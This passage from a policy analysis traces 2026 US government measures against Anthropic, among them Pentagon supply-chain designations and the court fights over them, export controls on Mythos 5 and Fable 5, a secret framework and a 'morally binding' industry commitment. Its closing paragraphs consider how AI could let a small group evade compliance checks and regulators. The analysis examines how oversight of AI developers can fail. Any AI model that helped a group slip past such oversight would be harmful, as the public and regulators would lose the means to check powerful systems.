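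Anthropic refused to sell its model for two uses, but it didn't cut off the military's access. The government stopped buying from Anthropic and made its contractors do the same. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026).

Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, one of the most capable models, amid the dispute. The cause was most likely the supply-chain decision rather than the export controls, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and the export controls applied to foreigners. The NSA lost this access just after Trump's order made its director responsible for judging which models were dangerous.

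The Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic states in its own brief (Anthropic, 2026) that it didn't receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

| Date | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks one designation for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the other, but agree to hurry |
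| Late August | The court largely sides with Anthropic | |
| September | | A divided panel upholds the designation |

The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In September, the Pentagon told the Washington court that this ruling did not affect the other designation (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). By late October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

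Anthropic could at least challenge this decision in two courts, and it won in one of them. But more than six months after the Pentagon acted, it still had no final ruling. An AI company could lose most of its customers in that time, even if the courts eventually ruled in its favor.

### A secret framework and a moral commitment

Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration didn't publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Developers that took part could presumably read it, but the public couldn't check whether officials applied the same standards to every company.

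On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it. The agreement leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

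An auditor who reports to a company's board might discover that an executive was misusing a model. But if the board did nothing, a moral commitment wouldn't give the auditor or anyone else the power to stop the misuse.

### A security measure or a licensing system without a law

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. The president's officials decide what standards a frontier model has to meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Congress never explicitly gave them that authority, and they haven't published their criteria. The think tank imagines a president giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, without outsiders finding out.

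A post by Lutnick on X supports part of this. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests that officials could also have refused.

Many people suspected that the government was taking revenge on Anthropic. Two days after the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having kicked the company out of the Pentagon "forever". The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right about GPT-5.5, that looks like unequal treatment.

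There is also a good case that the security concern was real. The administration held back OpenAI's model too, although it wasn't fighting OpenAI in court. It ended the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, once the company had fixed the specific problem, and could easily have kept them in place if it had wanted to ruin Anthropic. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis considers a legitimate cybersecurity concern plausible and rejects the idea that Washington was using a kill switch against Europe. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the controls plausible, but not the basis for the supply-chain designation. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

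Officials may well have been right to worry about Fable and still have built a licensing system without a law. That is a problem even if their concern was sincere, because the next official to use the same power might have worse reasons. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had asked for this blocking power, along with protections against political favouritism. The power came without those protections, some of which the FRONTIER Act would add.

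### Whether Anthropic lost its own access

These events fell very unevenly on the people who used the models and the people who controlled them.

| Who acted | Who lost access | Could the developer still use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in April | The public, which never had Mythos | Yes |
| The White House and the Pentagon, from February | Federal agencies, and contractors in their government work | Yes |
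| The Commerce Department, on 12 June | All foreign nationals | Only its American staff, without a licence |
| Anthropic, complying on the same day | All other customers | As above |
| OpenAI, on 26 June | Everyone except approved partners | Yes |

For two weeks, the June order barred Anthropic from letting its own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Rozenshtein noted that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Albergotti thought that if the order had lasted, developing frontier models might even have become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at the leading companies.

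But the rule restricted people by nationality, not by how much power they had. An American executive could still give Mythos 5 any instruction, and the order's published terms did not require Anthropic to stop training or hand over the weights. The order therefore mostly revoked users' access. Anthropic lost sales and some of its staff's work, but its leaders kept their own access to the model.

A nationality rule restricts a developer's internal work only while the developer needs foreign researchers. If AI systems did those researchers' work, a handful of American executives could continue it while fully complying with the same order.

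Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because it hadn't published the weights. Lutnick had no such power over two Chinese models released around the same time. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the order, and that its rival Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later. Neither model was clearly as capable as Mythos.

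Anthropic also chose to obey, although it said publicly that the order was wrong. It was about to sell shares to investors, its executives could have faced prosecution, and it needed American data centres and customers. Those are strong reasons for an ordinary company to obey, but they would matter much less to a group whose AI could earn its money, run its machines and protect it from the police.

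Compliance was easy to check in June because hundreds of millions of people could see that Fable was no longer available. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic's leaders to stop using Mythos themselves, no customer would have known whether they complied. Officials would have needed inspectors at the company's data centres or an informant on its staff.
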